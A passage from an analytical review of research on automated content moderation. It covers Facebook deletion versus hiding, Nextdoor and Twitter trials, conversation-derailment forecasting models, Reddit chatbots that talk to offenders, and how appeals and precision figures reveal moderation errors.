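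In an invented example, the share of comments that Facebook deletes jumps from 20% to 70% at the threshold, and the authors' later violations drop from 0.30 to 0.25 each. Crossing the threshold changed what happened to only half of the comments. If the average over all authors fell by 0.05, it must have fallen by 0.10 among the authors of that half. In general, the effect is the jump in the outcome divided by the jump in the treatment:

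effect = (0.25 − 0.30) / (0.70 − 0.20) = −0.10.

The result applies only to comments that Facebook deletes because they crossed the threshold, not to those it would have deleted or kept regardless. The method also assumes that crossing the threshold affects authors only through the deletion and whatever comes with it.

### Hiding and deletion on Facebook

Manoel Horta Ribeiro, Justin Cheng and Robert West used this method in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*. They analysed 412 million public comments that adults in the United States wrote in English between June and August 2022. A classifier scored the comments for violence and incitement. If a comment's score exceeded one threshold, Facebook hid it from readers unless they switched to a view of all comments. Above a higher threshold, Facebook deleted the comment immediately and told its author that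 it went against policy. Facebook warned first offenders that another violation might lead to a restriction, and blocked people with one recent violation from posting for 24 hours. The notice reproduced in the paper also let commenters say whether they agreed with the decision.

For each user, the researchers took the first comment that scored within 0.05 of a threshold. They then counted how much the user posted over the next one to four weeks and, as a measure of later violations, how many of the user's comments Facebook hid or deleted. For users Facebook suspended, they left out the day of the suspension, when those users could not have broken a rule.

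The table gives the estimated change per user after a deletion. An asterisk marks an estimate that is not statistically significant.

| Days after the comment | First offenders: violations | First offenders: posts and comments | Repeat offenders: violations | Repeat offenders: posts and comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | −0.12 | −4.6 | −0.11 | −3.4* |
| 14 | −0.14 | −5.7 | −0.16 | −6.1* |
| 21 | −0.20 | −4.0* | −0.17* | −11.1* |
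| 28 | −0.19 | −2.0* | −0.28 | −9.8* |

First offenders whose comments scored just below the deletion threshold had an average of 0.23 later violations in seven days, so a drop of 0.12 is about half. Part of the drop came from reduced posting, since deletion cut the number of posts that week by about a third (4.6 from a baseline of about 13). Violations per hundred posts also fell, from roughly 1.8 to 1.3, which suggests that people became more careful too.

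Over four weeks the loss of posts shrank to 2.0, while the reduction in violations grew to 0.19. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that deletion deterred people from breaking the rules but not from commenting. That is a reasonable reading, but the four-week estimate for posting is very imprecise and is compatible with anything from 10 fewer posts to 6 more. Also, well over half of the four-week reduction in violations had already happened by the end of the first week. Because the figures cover the whole period since the comment, they show that people didn't offset the reduction by breaking the rules more later, but they are weaker evidence that the warning was still working in the fourth week.

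Repeat offenders reduced their violations by similar amounts, apart from an uncertain estimate at three weeks. We can't tell how much the suspension added, because every repeat offender who lost a comment was also suspended. We also can't conclude from the similar figures that a warning works as well as a day's suspension, since people who have already ignored one warning may be harder to deter.

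Hiding, by contrast, had no detectable effect on first offenders, repeat offenders or the threads where the comments appeared. For first offenders, the estimated effect was an increase of 0.007 violations over seven days. This analysis included more than 720,000 users, enough to rule out a reduction larger than about 0.011, a tenth of the effect of deletion.

The method passed the usual checks. Comments did not cluster just below either threshold, the results barely changed when the researchers varied the band of scores, and placebo tests on earlier behaviour showed no significant differences.

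### What deletion does to a conversation

The researchers also followed the threads in which borderline comments appeared. In threads with no more than 20 earlier comments, deletion reduced later violations by 0.95 per thread, compared with an average of about 1.5 in threads just below the threshold. Most of this reduction came from other people, since it was still 0.88 when the original author's comments were left out.

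The other participants received no notice and saw no sign that a comment had been deleted. They may have behaved better because they no longer had the comment to retaliate against, or because the warned author stopped provoking them. In threads with more than 20 earlier comments, the estimates were too imprecise to show whether deletion helped or harmed. A single comment may also matter less in those threads, since fewer people are likely to see it.

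Deletion reduced the number of later comments in the short threads by about 13, out of an average of 28. For every comment that Facebook would have hidden or deleted, people left about 13 others unwritten. Nobody may miss these if they were part of a quarrel, but when the deletion was a mistake, everyone in the thread loses the discussion that would have followed.

### Why hiding changes so little

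Grüning and Katsaros (2026) argue in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* that the simplest explanation for the Facebook result is that Facebook tells users when it deletes their comments but not when it hides them, and people can't respond to a penalty they don't know about. This fits the figures, but other differences could contribute. Facebook hides comments at a lower score than it deletes them, so people whose comments were hidden may have broken the rules less often to begin with. Deletion also combines the removal, the warning and the threat of further penalties, and the study can't show which of these changed people's behaviour.

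Grüning and Katsaros tested hiding in two randomised trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, with 100,000 users each. In 2022, for half of the users, Nextdoor hid comments that a member had reported and that a model predicted moderators would remove. Because reports often came late, this cut views of offensive comments by only 12%. In the second trial, which began in November 2023, Nextdoor used Perspective to score posts and comments as soon as people wrote them, and hid those that scored 0.70 or more. This cut views of offensive posts by 95%. Neither trial changed how often people visited, how much they read or wrote, or how much offensive content they produced.

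In these trials, Nextdoor randomised who could see the offensive content, not whose content it hid, so an author in either group could have a post hidden from the people in the test group. Unlike the Facebook study, the trials therefore measured whether people behave differently when they see less abuse. They did not test the explanation about notice, as Grüning and Katsaros acknowledge in calling for trials that inform authors.

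Even a 95% reduction was a small change to what people read. In the later trial, offensive posts made up fewer than one in a thousand of the posts the control group viewed. Removing so few posts may not be enough to change users' behaviour. The result is still useful to platforms, since it suggests that hiding abuse doesn't drive users away.

Hiding comments can be worthwhile even if it doesn't change anyone's behavior, because it spares readers the abuse. Authors who don't know about the hiding also have no reason to censor themselves.

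### Effects at one threshold, and on whom

The Facebook estimates apply only to comments near the thresholds in use in 2022. A platform can't conclude from them that it would halve violations by deleting everything above a lower score, or that deletion has the same effect on someone who makes an unmistakable threat. The estimates may also understate the effect of deleting a comment compared with leaving it alone, because Facebook hid most of the comparison comments, which fell just short of deletion.

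The results may also not carry over to toxicity in general. A person who learns that a comment counted as a threat may be embarrassed or alarmed, while someone who loses a comment for calling a councillor an idiot may just be angry. Meta supplied the data, and one of the three authors worked there. Outsiders cannot repeat the analysis because Facebook's scores and thresholds are private, which matters more than the affiliation.

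The measure of later violations depends on Facebook's own systems. A user who learned to word threats so that the classifier missed them would appear to have reformed. So would a user who had never threatened anyone but stopped using a harmless expression that the classifier mistook for a threat.

The study can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't separate rightly deleted comments from wrongly deleted ones. This gap is serious because mistakes are likely to be most common near the threshold, where the classifier is least sure of the comments it deletes. The average effect could conceal opposite reactions. People who had broken the rule might have become more careful while people who hadn't became resentful, or both groups might have written less. For someone who did nothing wrong, losing a third of a week's comments is only a harm, and a fall in "violations" may be self-censorship.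 To find out, researchers would need to have people judge a sample of the comments near the threshold, then estimate the effect of deletion separately for those that broke the rule and those that didn't.

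## Randomised and field experiments: prompts, warnings and forecasts

A randomised experiment assigns prompts or warnings by chance, so the result applies to everyone in the trial, not only to people whose comments scored near a threshold. Researchers have tested interventions before someone starts to write, when they press send, and after the post is public. Earlier interventions can prevent more harm but rely more heavily on prediction.

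### Forecasting a hostile conversation

A platform has to predict which conversations will turn hostile if it is to step in before anyone is abusive. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2018) introduced this as a task for software in *Conversations Gone Awry*. They collected 1,270 discussions between Wikipedia editors that began politely, half of which ended in a personal attack by one of the first two people to comment. They paired each of these with a discussion from the same page that stayed civil, so that a model couldn't succeed just by learning which topics cause more quarrels.

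Their model used only the first comment and the first reply. It based its predictions on signs of politeness or directness, and on the type of opening, such as a request for help or a dispute about a fact. Discussions that opened with a direct question, or with a sentence beginning with "you", were more likely to end in an attack. Greetings, thanks and cautious phrases such as "it seems" were more common at the start of discussions that stayed civil. Given two discussions, one of which ended in an attack, the model correctly identified that one 61.6% of the time, or 64.9% when it also used Perspective's scores. Human volunteers were correct 72% of the time, and random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

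Newer models read the whole conversation so far and update the forecast after every comment. The table shows results for discussions on the debating forum Change My View, half of which ended with a comment that moderators removed as rude or hostile. CRAFT dates from 2019. Gemma 2, a Google language model, was the most accurate of the 13 models compared in *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?*. The last two rows show results for two methods that Kim and colleagues tested to reduce Gemma 2's false alarms.

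| Model | Accuracy | Civil discussions flagged | Attacks forecast in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 62.8% | 55.5% | 81.1% |
| Gemma 2 | 70.9% | 34.3% | 76.1% |
| Gemma 2 with a waiting rule | 70.9% | 26.7% | 68.4% |
| Gemma 2 with a higher threshold | 70.0% | 26.7% | 66.8% |

Kim and colleagues think the usual training method makes false alarms more likely. The training data record only how each discussion ended, so developers train the model to predict the final comment from everything before it. The model becomes good at recognising tension but learns little about how it fades.

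Their waiting rule is meant to make up for this. Whenever the forecast passes the threshold, a language model writes ten possible next replies, and the forecasting model scores the conversation again with each one added separately. If at least eight of the ten would bring the forecast below the threshold, the system holds the alert and waits for the next real comment. The rule reduced false alarms by more than a fifth, but the system also caught fewer attacks.

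A higher threshold would have achieved nearly as much as the waiting rule, catching only 1.6 percentage points fewer attacks. But Kim and colleagues chose that threshold by looking at the test results, which no real site could do. *Forecasting Conversation Derailments Through Generation* (2025) also has a model write possible continuations, and notes that their tone can be wrong because the model has no information about who will speak next.

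A site could instead let the model withdraw an alert once the conversation seems to calm down. In the 13-model comparison, Gemma 2 issued an alert and later withdrew it in 15% of the discussions. Withdrawing it was right in 8.4% of all discussions and wrong in 6.6%, only slightly better than chance.

If only 5% of discussions on an ordinary forum ended in an attack, then out of 1,000 discussions, Gemma 2 with the waiting rule would flag about 34 of the 50 that ended in an attack and about 254 of the 950 that stayed civil. Nearly nine in ten alerts would be false. A site could hardly justify locking a discussion or restricting its participants on that basis, but it might reasonably show participants the forecast.

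### Showing writers the forecast

In *Thread With Caution*, Chang, Schluger and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2022) tested whether people write differently when they can see a forecast. They built ConvoWizard, a browser extension for Change My View that uses CRAFT. When a user clicks "reply", the extension displays a warning if the forecast for the discussion is above 0.55. It also scores the draft every five seconds and shows whether the reply is likely to raise the tension or, in an already tense discussion, lower it. The researchers worded the messages as information about "tension", without blaming the user or giving advice.

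In the first phase, 47 people used the extension for 30 days and completed a survey. Of these, 77% found its feedback on their drafts at least somewhat useful, and 54% believed it had kept them from posting something they would have regretted. They had volunteered for a study of civility, so they were probably more open to such advice than most users.

Fourteen people completed the second phase, a 60-day experiment. For each post whose discussion a participant joined, the extension was randomly set either to display its forecasts or only to record them. Chang and colleagues then compared 334 pairs of replies. Each pair consisted of two replies by the same person at the same level of risk, one written with the forecasts displayed and one without.

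In discussions that CRAFT classified as at risk, participants spent 9% longer on a reply when the display was on (an average of 190 seconds, compared with 174 when it was off). They also wrote more formally and asked more questions. A draft's risk score tended to rise slightly as the person wrote when the display was off (a correlation of 0.05 between time and risk) and to fall slightly when it was on (−0.06).

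Chang and colleagues interpret the extra time as a response to the warnings, because the increase in time was not statistically significant in calm discussions. But the estimated increase in calm discussions was almost as large, at 7% (133 seconds against 124), so the data don't show that the effect was confined to discussions at risk. In calm discussions, the risk scores of drafts also fell less consistently with the display on than with it off (−0.06 against −0.13), the opposite of what the designers intended. The experiment is too small to settle either point.

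The study also does not show whether the discussions became more civil, because the researchers measured only how people wrote their replies. A larger trial of the same design could test this, because the extension records its forecasts even when it hides them. Researchers could compare how often discussions ended in an attack when the alert was hidden and when participants saw it.

At least one large network has used forecasts in this way. Nextdoor (2022) announced a reminder for users in the United States that appears before they comment on a thread that a model predicts will become heated. The model uses the whole conversation, so people can get the reminder before they start writing. The reminder offers tips for a more empathetic discussion and doesn't stop anyone from commenting. The announcement doesn't report an error rate or measure the reminder's effect on behaviour.

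### Asking people to reconsider a draft

Twitter intervened slightly later, after a user pressed send on a reply. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) reports a six-week trial with 219,052 users that began in February 2021. Users entered the trial the first time they tried to send a reply in English that Twitter's model scored as offensive. Half of them saw a prompt that let them edit the reply, delete it or send it as it was. The other half never saw a prompt. Twitter showed each user at most two prompts a day.

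Users sent 69% of the prompted replies unchanged, cancelled 9% and revised 22%. Of 100 revisions the researchers examined, 37 were less offensive than the original, 60 were equally offensive and 3 were more offensive. In 23 cases the user had made no real change, and in 18 the user had only disguised a swear word, for example with asterisks. Altogether, about 17 of every 100 prompts led someone to cancel a reply or make it less offensive.

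Over the six weeks, users in the prompted group sent an average of 5.80 offensive replies each, 6.4% fewer than the average of 6.20 in the control group. Offensive replies were identified by Twitter's own model, so a disguised swear word that the model missed would have looked like an improvement. The total number of replies did not change significantly.

The prompts also seem to have influenced what people wrote later. In the prompted group, 12.9% fewer users wrote five or more replies that qualified for a prompt. Responses to prompted users' flagged replies were also slightly less likely to be offensive (2.9%, compared with 3.1% in the control group). However, users became more likely to ignore the prompt each time they saw it, and six weeks is too short to tell whether the benefit lasts once the prompt is familiar.

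All three researchers worked for Twitter at the time, and the company funded the study. It is still much stronger evidence than the figures platforms usually publish. In its 2022 announcement, Nextdoor reported that users edited or withheld more than 34% of posts and comments after seeing its reminders about offensive or racist language. That is close to Twitter's 31%, but fewer than half of the revisions examined on Twitter made the reply less offensive, so how often people edit is a poor measure of success. In its log of inclusion measures, Nextdoor also credits one of these reminders with a 30% reduction in uncivil content, but doesn't say what it compared.

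Nextdoor also shows a reminder when it detects potentially racist phrases such as "All Lives Matter", which it bans when people use them to undermine racial equality. If the software only matches phrases, someone who quotes the slogan to criticise it will get the same reminder as someone who endorses it.

### Warning people who have already used hateful language

A warning sent after someone posts can refer to what they wrote, so it depends less on prediction. Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues tested such warnings on Twitter in 2020 in *Short of Suspension*. They waited for Twitter to suspend users who had posted hateful words, then looked for those users' followers who had used a hateful word in at least 3% of their own recent tweets. They found 4,327 such followers of 27 suspended users.

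The researchers randomly assigned each follower to receive one of six warnings or to a control group that received nothing. They sent the warnings as public tweets from accounts with about 100 followers each. In a typical warning, the sender told the recipient that Twitter had suspended someone they followed, that the sender suspected hateful language was the reason, and that the recipient could be suspended too.

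In the following week, warned users reduced the share of their tweets containing a hateful word by 0.7 percentage points, a tenth of the pre-warning average of about 7%. The researchers found no lasting effect over four weeks. The reduction is much smaller than the one that followed deletions and warnings on Facebook, but a warning from a stranger with 100 followers carries less authority than one from the platform, and no posts were deleted in this experiment.

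The six messages formed three pairs. The first pair varied how much a user would seem to lose from a suspension, the second how credible the threat was, and the third how legitimate the warning appeared. In the less legitimate version, for instance, the sender admitted not knowing much about Twitter. The more legitimate version had the largest estimated effect, a reduction of perhaps 15% to 20%. Neither message in the first pair had an effect distinguishable from zero.

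The differences between the wordings were not statistically significant. With only about 600 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference, so it doesn't show that wording is unimportant. Yildirim and colleagues suggest that the warnings may have worked by making people think about their language rather than fear suspension. The weak results for the messages about what users would lose if suspended fit that explanation. None of the messages appeared to make people more hateful, although Yildirim and colleagues caution that an official warning from Twitter might provoke more resentment than one from an ordinary user.

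### Chatbots that talk to offenders

A conversation might achieve more than a single message. *Taming toxic talk* (Foote, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Reddit with the agreement of moderators in seven communities. The researchers invited users if moderators or automated rules had removed their comments and Perspective had also scored those comments as toxic, with a minimum score of 0.70 for human removals and 0.85 for automated ones. Requiring both signals was meant to reduce the risk of approaching someone because of a false positive.

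The experiment had two waves between August 2023 and April 2024. About 12% of the people invited, 893 in all, agreed to take part. They were randomly assigned to a control group or to a chatbot built on one of OpenAI's GPT models. In the first wave, the bots asked why the person had written the removed comment. One bot then told stories to show why the comment was inappropriate, another referred to the community's rules, and a third had no particular strategy. Many participants found these bots condescending. In the second wave, the bots asked more general questions, such as what makes an online conversation productive, or whether the person had ever done something online that they weren't proud of.

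Some of the conversations were surprisingly candid. One participant said they were raised to believe that anyone who doesn't push back is losing, and others asked for advice on how to stay calm. The share of conversations with some self-reflection rose from 12% in the first wave to 34% in the second, while the share with some hostility fell from 29% to 11%. The gentler approach may not explain all of this improvement, because people weren't randomly assigned to the two waves. Only 9% of those invited to the second wave accepted, compared with 20% in the first, and those who did may have been more cooperative to begin with.

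None of this measurably changed behaviour. Over four weeks, people who had talked to a bot did not differ significantly from the control group in the average toxicity of their comments, the share that were toxic, or how likely moderators were to remove another of their comments. They also commented about as often. In the second wave, suspensions did not differ significantly either. People who had reflective conversations improved no more than those who didn't.

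One possible reason is that many participants had little room to improve. Foote and colleagues cite earlier research on Reddit that found more than two-thirds of accounts posting extremely toxic comments do so only occasionally. The users with the most toxic histories, who had the most room to improve, were more likely to be hostile to the bot. Foote and colleagues also acknowledge that participants may have said what they thought the bot or its makers wanted to hear.

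The null result applies to people who agreed to a conversation, which was typically short, with a median of three messages from each side. Some of the bots used GPT-3.5 and others GPT-4, both now old models. A bot that converses better might have more effect, but the conversations in this trial were polite and reflective and the result was still null, so what people say to such a tool may be a poor guide to whether it works.

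### Predicting who will offend

Past behaviour helps to predict future behaviour, as the hostility of the most toxic users towards the bots suggests, but it is much less useful for picking out individuals. Even a model that ranks users by their risk of a ban as well as Cheng and colleagues' did can be wrong about most of the people it flags, because bans are rare.

The Twitter experiment on suspension warnings included a cruder forecast. To find accounts that Twitter might soon suspend, Yildirim and colleagues selected 5,754 users who had recently posted a hateful word and whose accounts were less than a year old. Twitter suspended 59 of them (about 1%) within 14 days. They note that another study found a similar suspension rate, around 1.5%. The two figures may cover different lengths of time, but they don't suggest that the selection was much better than picking users at random. A platform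 that suspended everyone on the list would have suspended 5,695 people whom Twitter did not suspend in those two weeks. Some of them may have deserved suspension, since Twitter also left a lot of hate speech up.

In the study of Wikipedia discussions, a model that used only the editors' experience and whether they were anonymous picked the discussion that would end in an attack 51.2% of the time, barely better than chance. Using the wording of the first two comments raised this to 61.6%.

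Hostility also depends heavily on the situation. In the ConvoWizard survey, 68% of participants admitted posting an uncivil comment that they later regretted, even though they cared enough about civility to join the study. A forecast based on past offences will miss many such people, because most of what they have written is harmless.

None of these studies describes a platform that punished someone solely because a model predicted an offence. Meta's rule on disabling accounts for signals such as likes and group memberships comes closest, but those signals are things a person has done, and it is unclear from the rule how often Meta relies on them alone. Nextdoor's reminder responds to a forecast alone, but the forecast is about a conversation and users can ignore the reminder. The error rates are far too high for a sanction, apart from any moral objection to penalising people for something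 they haven't done.

### What happens to people warned by mistake

The trials mostly measure whether abuse falls on average, without separating people who deserved a warning from people who didn't, so their results can hide many mistaken warnings. Before Twitter's trial began, five people rated each of 1,929 replies that would have triggered a prompt, and the majority judged 5% of them not to be toxic. Precision was therefore 95%, which is high for toxicity detection. But users in the prompted group wrote 212,848 replies that qualified for a prompt during the trial. If 5% of those were also not toxic, more than 10,000 prompts were mistakes.

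It is not known how the people who received those prompts reacted. Katsaros and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how a prompt affects the user's own experience, and that someone defending themselves against abuse may find it unjustified. They take the steady total of replies as a sign that the prompts didn't silence people. That is reassuring about users in general, but it is weak evidence about a small group. If mistaken prompts went to 5% of users, and those users then wrote a fifth fewer replies, the average for everyone would fall by only 1%, which the trial was not precise enough to rule out.

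The ConvoWizard survey comes closer to measuring the effect of mistaken warnings, because it asked users about errors. Nearly 62% said that false positives were a common problem, while 34% said the same of missed tension. One would expect this from CRAFT, which flagged more than half of the civil discussions in the later comparison. One participant complained that the tool "seemed to say everything was in danger of tension". Another stopped paying much attention to the feedback on drafts because it kept changing, and suspected they were ignoring useful warnings too.

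Others changed harmless text to avoid warnings. One participant spent a lot of time rephrasing expressions that might have signalled tension in other contexts but didn't in that one. Another avoided the word "you" and anything with negative connotations, whether or not the message was confrontational. Some of the extra 9% of writing time that Chang and colleagues present as a sign of reflection may therefore have been wasted. They also worry that such tools could discourage disagreement or police the tone of groups that already struggle to be heard. Their survey can't show how common these effects are, because it relies on users' own judgement of which warnings were wrong and doesn't compare their later behaviour.

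In the Reddit trial, participants often objected that the chatbot didn't have enough context to see why their comment wasn't toxic. Some may have been making excuses and others may have been right, but Foote and colleagues did not analyse the two groups separately, so we cannot tell whether a chatbot that asks an innocent person to explain themselves does any harm.

The suspension warnings could also harm the suspended user, because each message publicly named that person and suggested that hateful language was the reason for the suspension. If Twitter had suspended the person by mistake, the warnings would have spread a false accusation among their followers. Yildirim and colleagues raise this problem and suggest leaving out the name, though they note that the warning would then need to be tested again. Before recommending that Twitter adopt such a scheme, they would want to know how often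 its suspensions are wrong and whether the errors fall more heavily on some groups. Some recipients may not have deserved a warning either, because the researchers chose them with a word list, which can't distinguish an insult from a quotation.

A trial like Twitter's could measure the effect of mistaken prompts directly. Users write their first flagged reply before they have seen any prompt, so the harmless replies among these should be alike in the prompted and control groups. Raters who didn't know which group a reply came from could identify the harmless ones. Researchers could then compare how many of these replies users posted in each group, how much they reworded them, and how often they wrote in the following weeks. If 5% of flagged replies are harmless, raters would need to read about 40,000 to find 2,000. With five ratings for each, as in Twitter's check before the trial, that is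 200,000 ratings, which a large platform could easily afford.

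## Platform records: what appeals and transparency reports reveal about errors

Large platforms have some evidence about the people they penalise by mistake, because some of those people appeal. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users in the European Union appealed 165 million moderation decisions in two years through the platforms' own complaint systems, and that the platforms reversed 30% of them. The share of all moderation decisions that were wrong could be far lower than 30% or, in principle, higher.

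### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

The overturn rate depends on who appeals and how the second reviewer decides, as well as on how many of the original decisions were wrong. Suppose two sites each delete a million comments, and 100,000 of each site's deletions are mistakes, an error rate of 10%. On the first site, users appeal 10% of the mistaken deletions and 1% of the correct ones, which makes 19,000 appeals. The reviewers recognise 80% of the appealed mistakes and reverse those 8,000 deletions, an overturn rate of 42%. On the second site, users appeal 5% of both groups, which makes 50,000 appeals. The reviewers recognise only 40% of the appealed mistakes and reverse those 2,000 deletions, an overturn rate of 4%.

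Some people don't appeal because they never hear about the decision. Meta's *Increasing Transparency through User Notifications* (2025) reports the share of removals for which users received a notice, excluding removals that Meta considers ineligible for one. This share rose from 81% in early 2024 to 90% in early 2025 on Facebook, and from 79% to 95% on Instagram. Meta removed about 790 million eligible items from Facebook in the first quarter of 2025, so users received no notice for up to 79 million of them.

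Others may find appealing too difficult. The European Commission has preliminarily found that Meta's mechanism for challenging moderation decisions falls short of the DSA, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. Users may also skip an appeal because Facebook and Instagram let them clear a first strike for a less serious violation by completing a short course on the rules. Meta reports in *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) that this scheme has removed over two million strikes. An innocent user who takes the course avoids the penalty, but Meta's records then show a completed course instead of a moderation error.

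Appealed decisions are unlikely to be typical. Someone who sells through an account has more reason to appeal a strike than someone who rarely posts, and an obviously wrong deletion probably provokes more appeals than a debatable one. The reviewer usually works from the same rules and training as the original system, and may also see the original decision. If the reviewer repeats the mistake, the appeal fails and the mistake is recorded as a correct decision.

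### The minimum that reversals set

Agarwal and colleagues argue that reversals set a minimum for the number of errors, although they accept that appeals are a poor basis for estimating it. If a platform reverses 47,000 removals because the content broke no rule, it made at least 47,000 mistakes, regardless of who appealed or why. Any mistakes that nobody appealed would add to that number.

Some reversals may themselves be mistakes, so the argument allows for them. Let D be the number of removals, R the number of reversals and ε the share of reversals that the platform should not have granted. The number of wrongful removals is then at least (1 − ε)R, and the share of removals that were wrongful is at least

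(1 − ε)R / D.

Agarwal and colleagues illustrate this with 1,000,000 removals, 47,000 reversals and a declared error budget of 3%. If every reversal was justified, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong and the platform missed its target. To find out how many unjustified reversals it would take to rescue the target, we set the minimum equal to the budget:

(1 − ε) × 47,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.03

1 − ε = 30,000 / 47,000 = 0.638

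ε = 0.362, or 36.2%.

The platform would have to argue that it granted more than about 17,000 of the 47,000 appeals by mistake. If every reversal is justified, the platform has already missed its target once it passes 30,000 reversals, about 64% of the eventual total. A platform that eventually makes 150,000 reversals would reach that point after only 20% of them.

This works only if the two counts describe the same decisions. Each reversal must concern one of the million removals, and the platform must count it once. Dividing this month's reversals by this month's removals doesn't meet this condition, because some of the reversals concern earlier removals. The second reviewer must also have applied the same rule to the same evidence, with the same standard of proof. If a platform restores posts whenever it is in doubt, many of its reversals won't be admissions of error. The platform must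 also have set the target in advance for this set of removals, because one bad month can be consistent with a target that is a long-run average or an aspiration.

Agarwal and colleagues think the most likely explanation for an apparent breach is mismatched records. For instance, a table of restored posts might include both posts restored after successful appeals and posts that the platform restored in bulk after withdrawing a faulty classifier.

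A low number of reversals doesn't show that a platform made few mistakes, because it could also have rejected most of the appeals. If it lets users appeal only 2% of its removals, it can't reverse more than 2%, so counting reversals can't show whether wrongful removals exceed a 3% limit. Counting reversals also misses errors that occur when the classifier and the reviewers misread the rules in the same way, and it offers the least protection to groups whose members rarely appeal.

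The same reasoning gives a maximum for recall. Suppose users report 140,000 posts that the platform had left up, and the platform then removes them under the same rule. If it removed 1,000,000 others, its recall was at most 1,000,000 out of 1,140,000, or 87.7%. This calculation is easier to get wrong, because the million must include every violating post that the platform removed by any route, and leaving some out would make recall look worse than it was.

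A platform that has no target might compare the number of removals it reverses on appeal with an audit in which reviewers recheck a random sample of removals. Agarwal and colleagues show why this comparison doesn't test how well the platform moderates. Suppose the audit produces an upper limit for wrongful removals that is too low only 2.5% of the time. Genuine reversals can't exceed the true number of wrongful removals, so they can exceed the limit only when the limit is too low. That happens at most 2.5% of the time, however badly the platform moderates, because worse moderation also raises the limit. Reversals above the limit therefore suggest a fault in the audit or the appeal records.

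The paper is purely theoretical. Agarwal and colleagues did not test the method on any platform's records, and they acknowledge that it would be useless in practice if reversals were far below every error budget.

### Meta's precision figures

Meta publishes the result of an audit, but has published no target of this kind. Its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) roughly estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, not counting action against large spam attacks. The company was removing millions of items a day at the time. The first systematic figures came a year later, when *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put precision at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. By the end of June 2026, precision averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*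 (2026).

Roughly one removal in eleven or twelve is therefore still wrong by Meta's own standards. Meta also points out that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted. That figure divides the same mistakes by all content instead of by removals, so it is close to a false positive rate. Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, reports that Meta counted more than 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, or about 570,000 a day across the two platforms.

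Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes how Meta estimates what share of the content it acted on actually broke its rules. Reviewers label samples of this content in several languages. Two people may label the same item, with a third to settle disagreements. This is a much better way to estimate errors than counting successful appeals, because the samples include content from people who never appealed.

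The measurement still reflects Meta's rules as Meta's reviewers understand them, so a mistaken removal counts as correct if the reviewers misread the rules in the same way as the classifier. It covers "the majority" of enforcement actions, and Meta does not say which ones it leaves out.

For toxicity, a bigger limitation is that Meta gives only one precision figure for each platform, covering all its rules. In the first quarter of 2025, it took action on 3.4 million posts for hateful conduct and 5.1 million for bullying, according to eMarketer. Together these come to about 1% of the roughly 960 million removals from Facebook and Instagram that were eligible for notice that quarter. Even if Meta had been wrong about every one of these posts, its overall precision would have fallen by only about a percentage point. Precision for hate speech may well be lower than the average, because hate speech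 is hard to classify, as the tests on labelled posts showed.

An average over time can also hide a short rise in errors. Meta disclosed in March 2026 that a bug had more than doubled its false positives for "a very brief period" in the last quarter of 2025. It did not say which rule was involved or how many people lost posts.

### What happened after January 2025

In January 2025 Meta decided to focus its automated searches mainly on illegal content and severe violations, and to rely more on user reports before acting on less severe ones. It also switched off some automated systems that made too many mistakes, raised the thresholds of others, and in some cases required more than one review before removing content. Meta had concluded that false positives were doing it more harm than it had assumed.

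Meta removed far fewer posts in the categories closest to toxicity. According to eMarketer, it acted against 7.4 million posts for hateful conduct in the first quarter of 2024 and 3.4 million a year later, while the number for bullying fell from 7.9 million to 5.1 million. Over the same period, Facebook removals eligible for notice fell from 1.1 billion to 790 million, although Instagram's rose slightly, from 161 million to 169 million. Users also appealed less, and Meta restored fewer posts.

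Meta reported that its mistakes in the United States had halved by the end of March 2025, and the drop exceeded 75% by the summer. Some of this drop may have come simply from removing less, an objection that the trade publication Social Media Today also raised. Precision, the share of removals that were correct, helps to show how much. Meta's estimate for December 2024 implies an error rate of 10% to 20%, and the rate was about 10% by the third quarter of 2025, so it fell by about half at most and may not have fallen at all.

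Assuming the American error rate matched the global one, a 75% drop in mistakes would mean that Meta halved its removals in the United States if the rate fell from 20% to 10%, or cut them by 75% if the rate was 10% all along. In the second case, fewer removals would explain the entire reduction in mistakes. The published numbers are too coarse to show which case is closer to the truth.

Meta uses prevalence to track how much more abuse stayed up. Prevalence is the share of views that went to violating content, and Meta estimates it by labelling samples of content. The prevalence of bullying on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% at the end of 2024 to 0.07–0.08% in the first quarter of 2025, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. SMEX, a digital rights organisation based in Lebanon, warned that small increases like this may mask larger ones, because a company that looks for fewer violations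 will find fewer. This objection is stronger against counts of removals than against prevalence, which doesn't depend on what the automated systems catch.

Prevalence estimates also have a weakness, because they change when the labeling changes. When the measured prevalence of bullying on Facebook rose again in the third quarter, Meta attributed the rise largely to better training for the reviewers who label the samples. In March 2026 it announced that its next reports would use AI tools in the measurement. The figures for early 2025 and mid-2026 therefore come from different methods.

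The clearest increase was in violent and graphic content on Facebook, which roughly tripled from 0.06–0.07% at the end of 2024 to 0.20–0.21% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta attributed the rise in the second quarter of 2025 to its efforts to reduce mistakes, a later rise to changes in labelling, and the latest to real-world events. By Meta's own account, then, the new policy caused part of the increase, though the size of that part is unknown.

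*Meta’s lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. Meta's stable prevalence figures don't disprove this, because the group may be counting comments that Meta's relaxed rules now permit. Meta's figures also cover all content, and comments could have worsened more than posts.

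### What the Digital Services Act makes public

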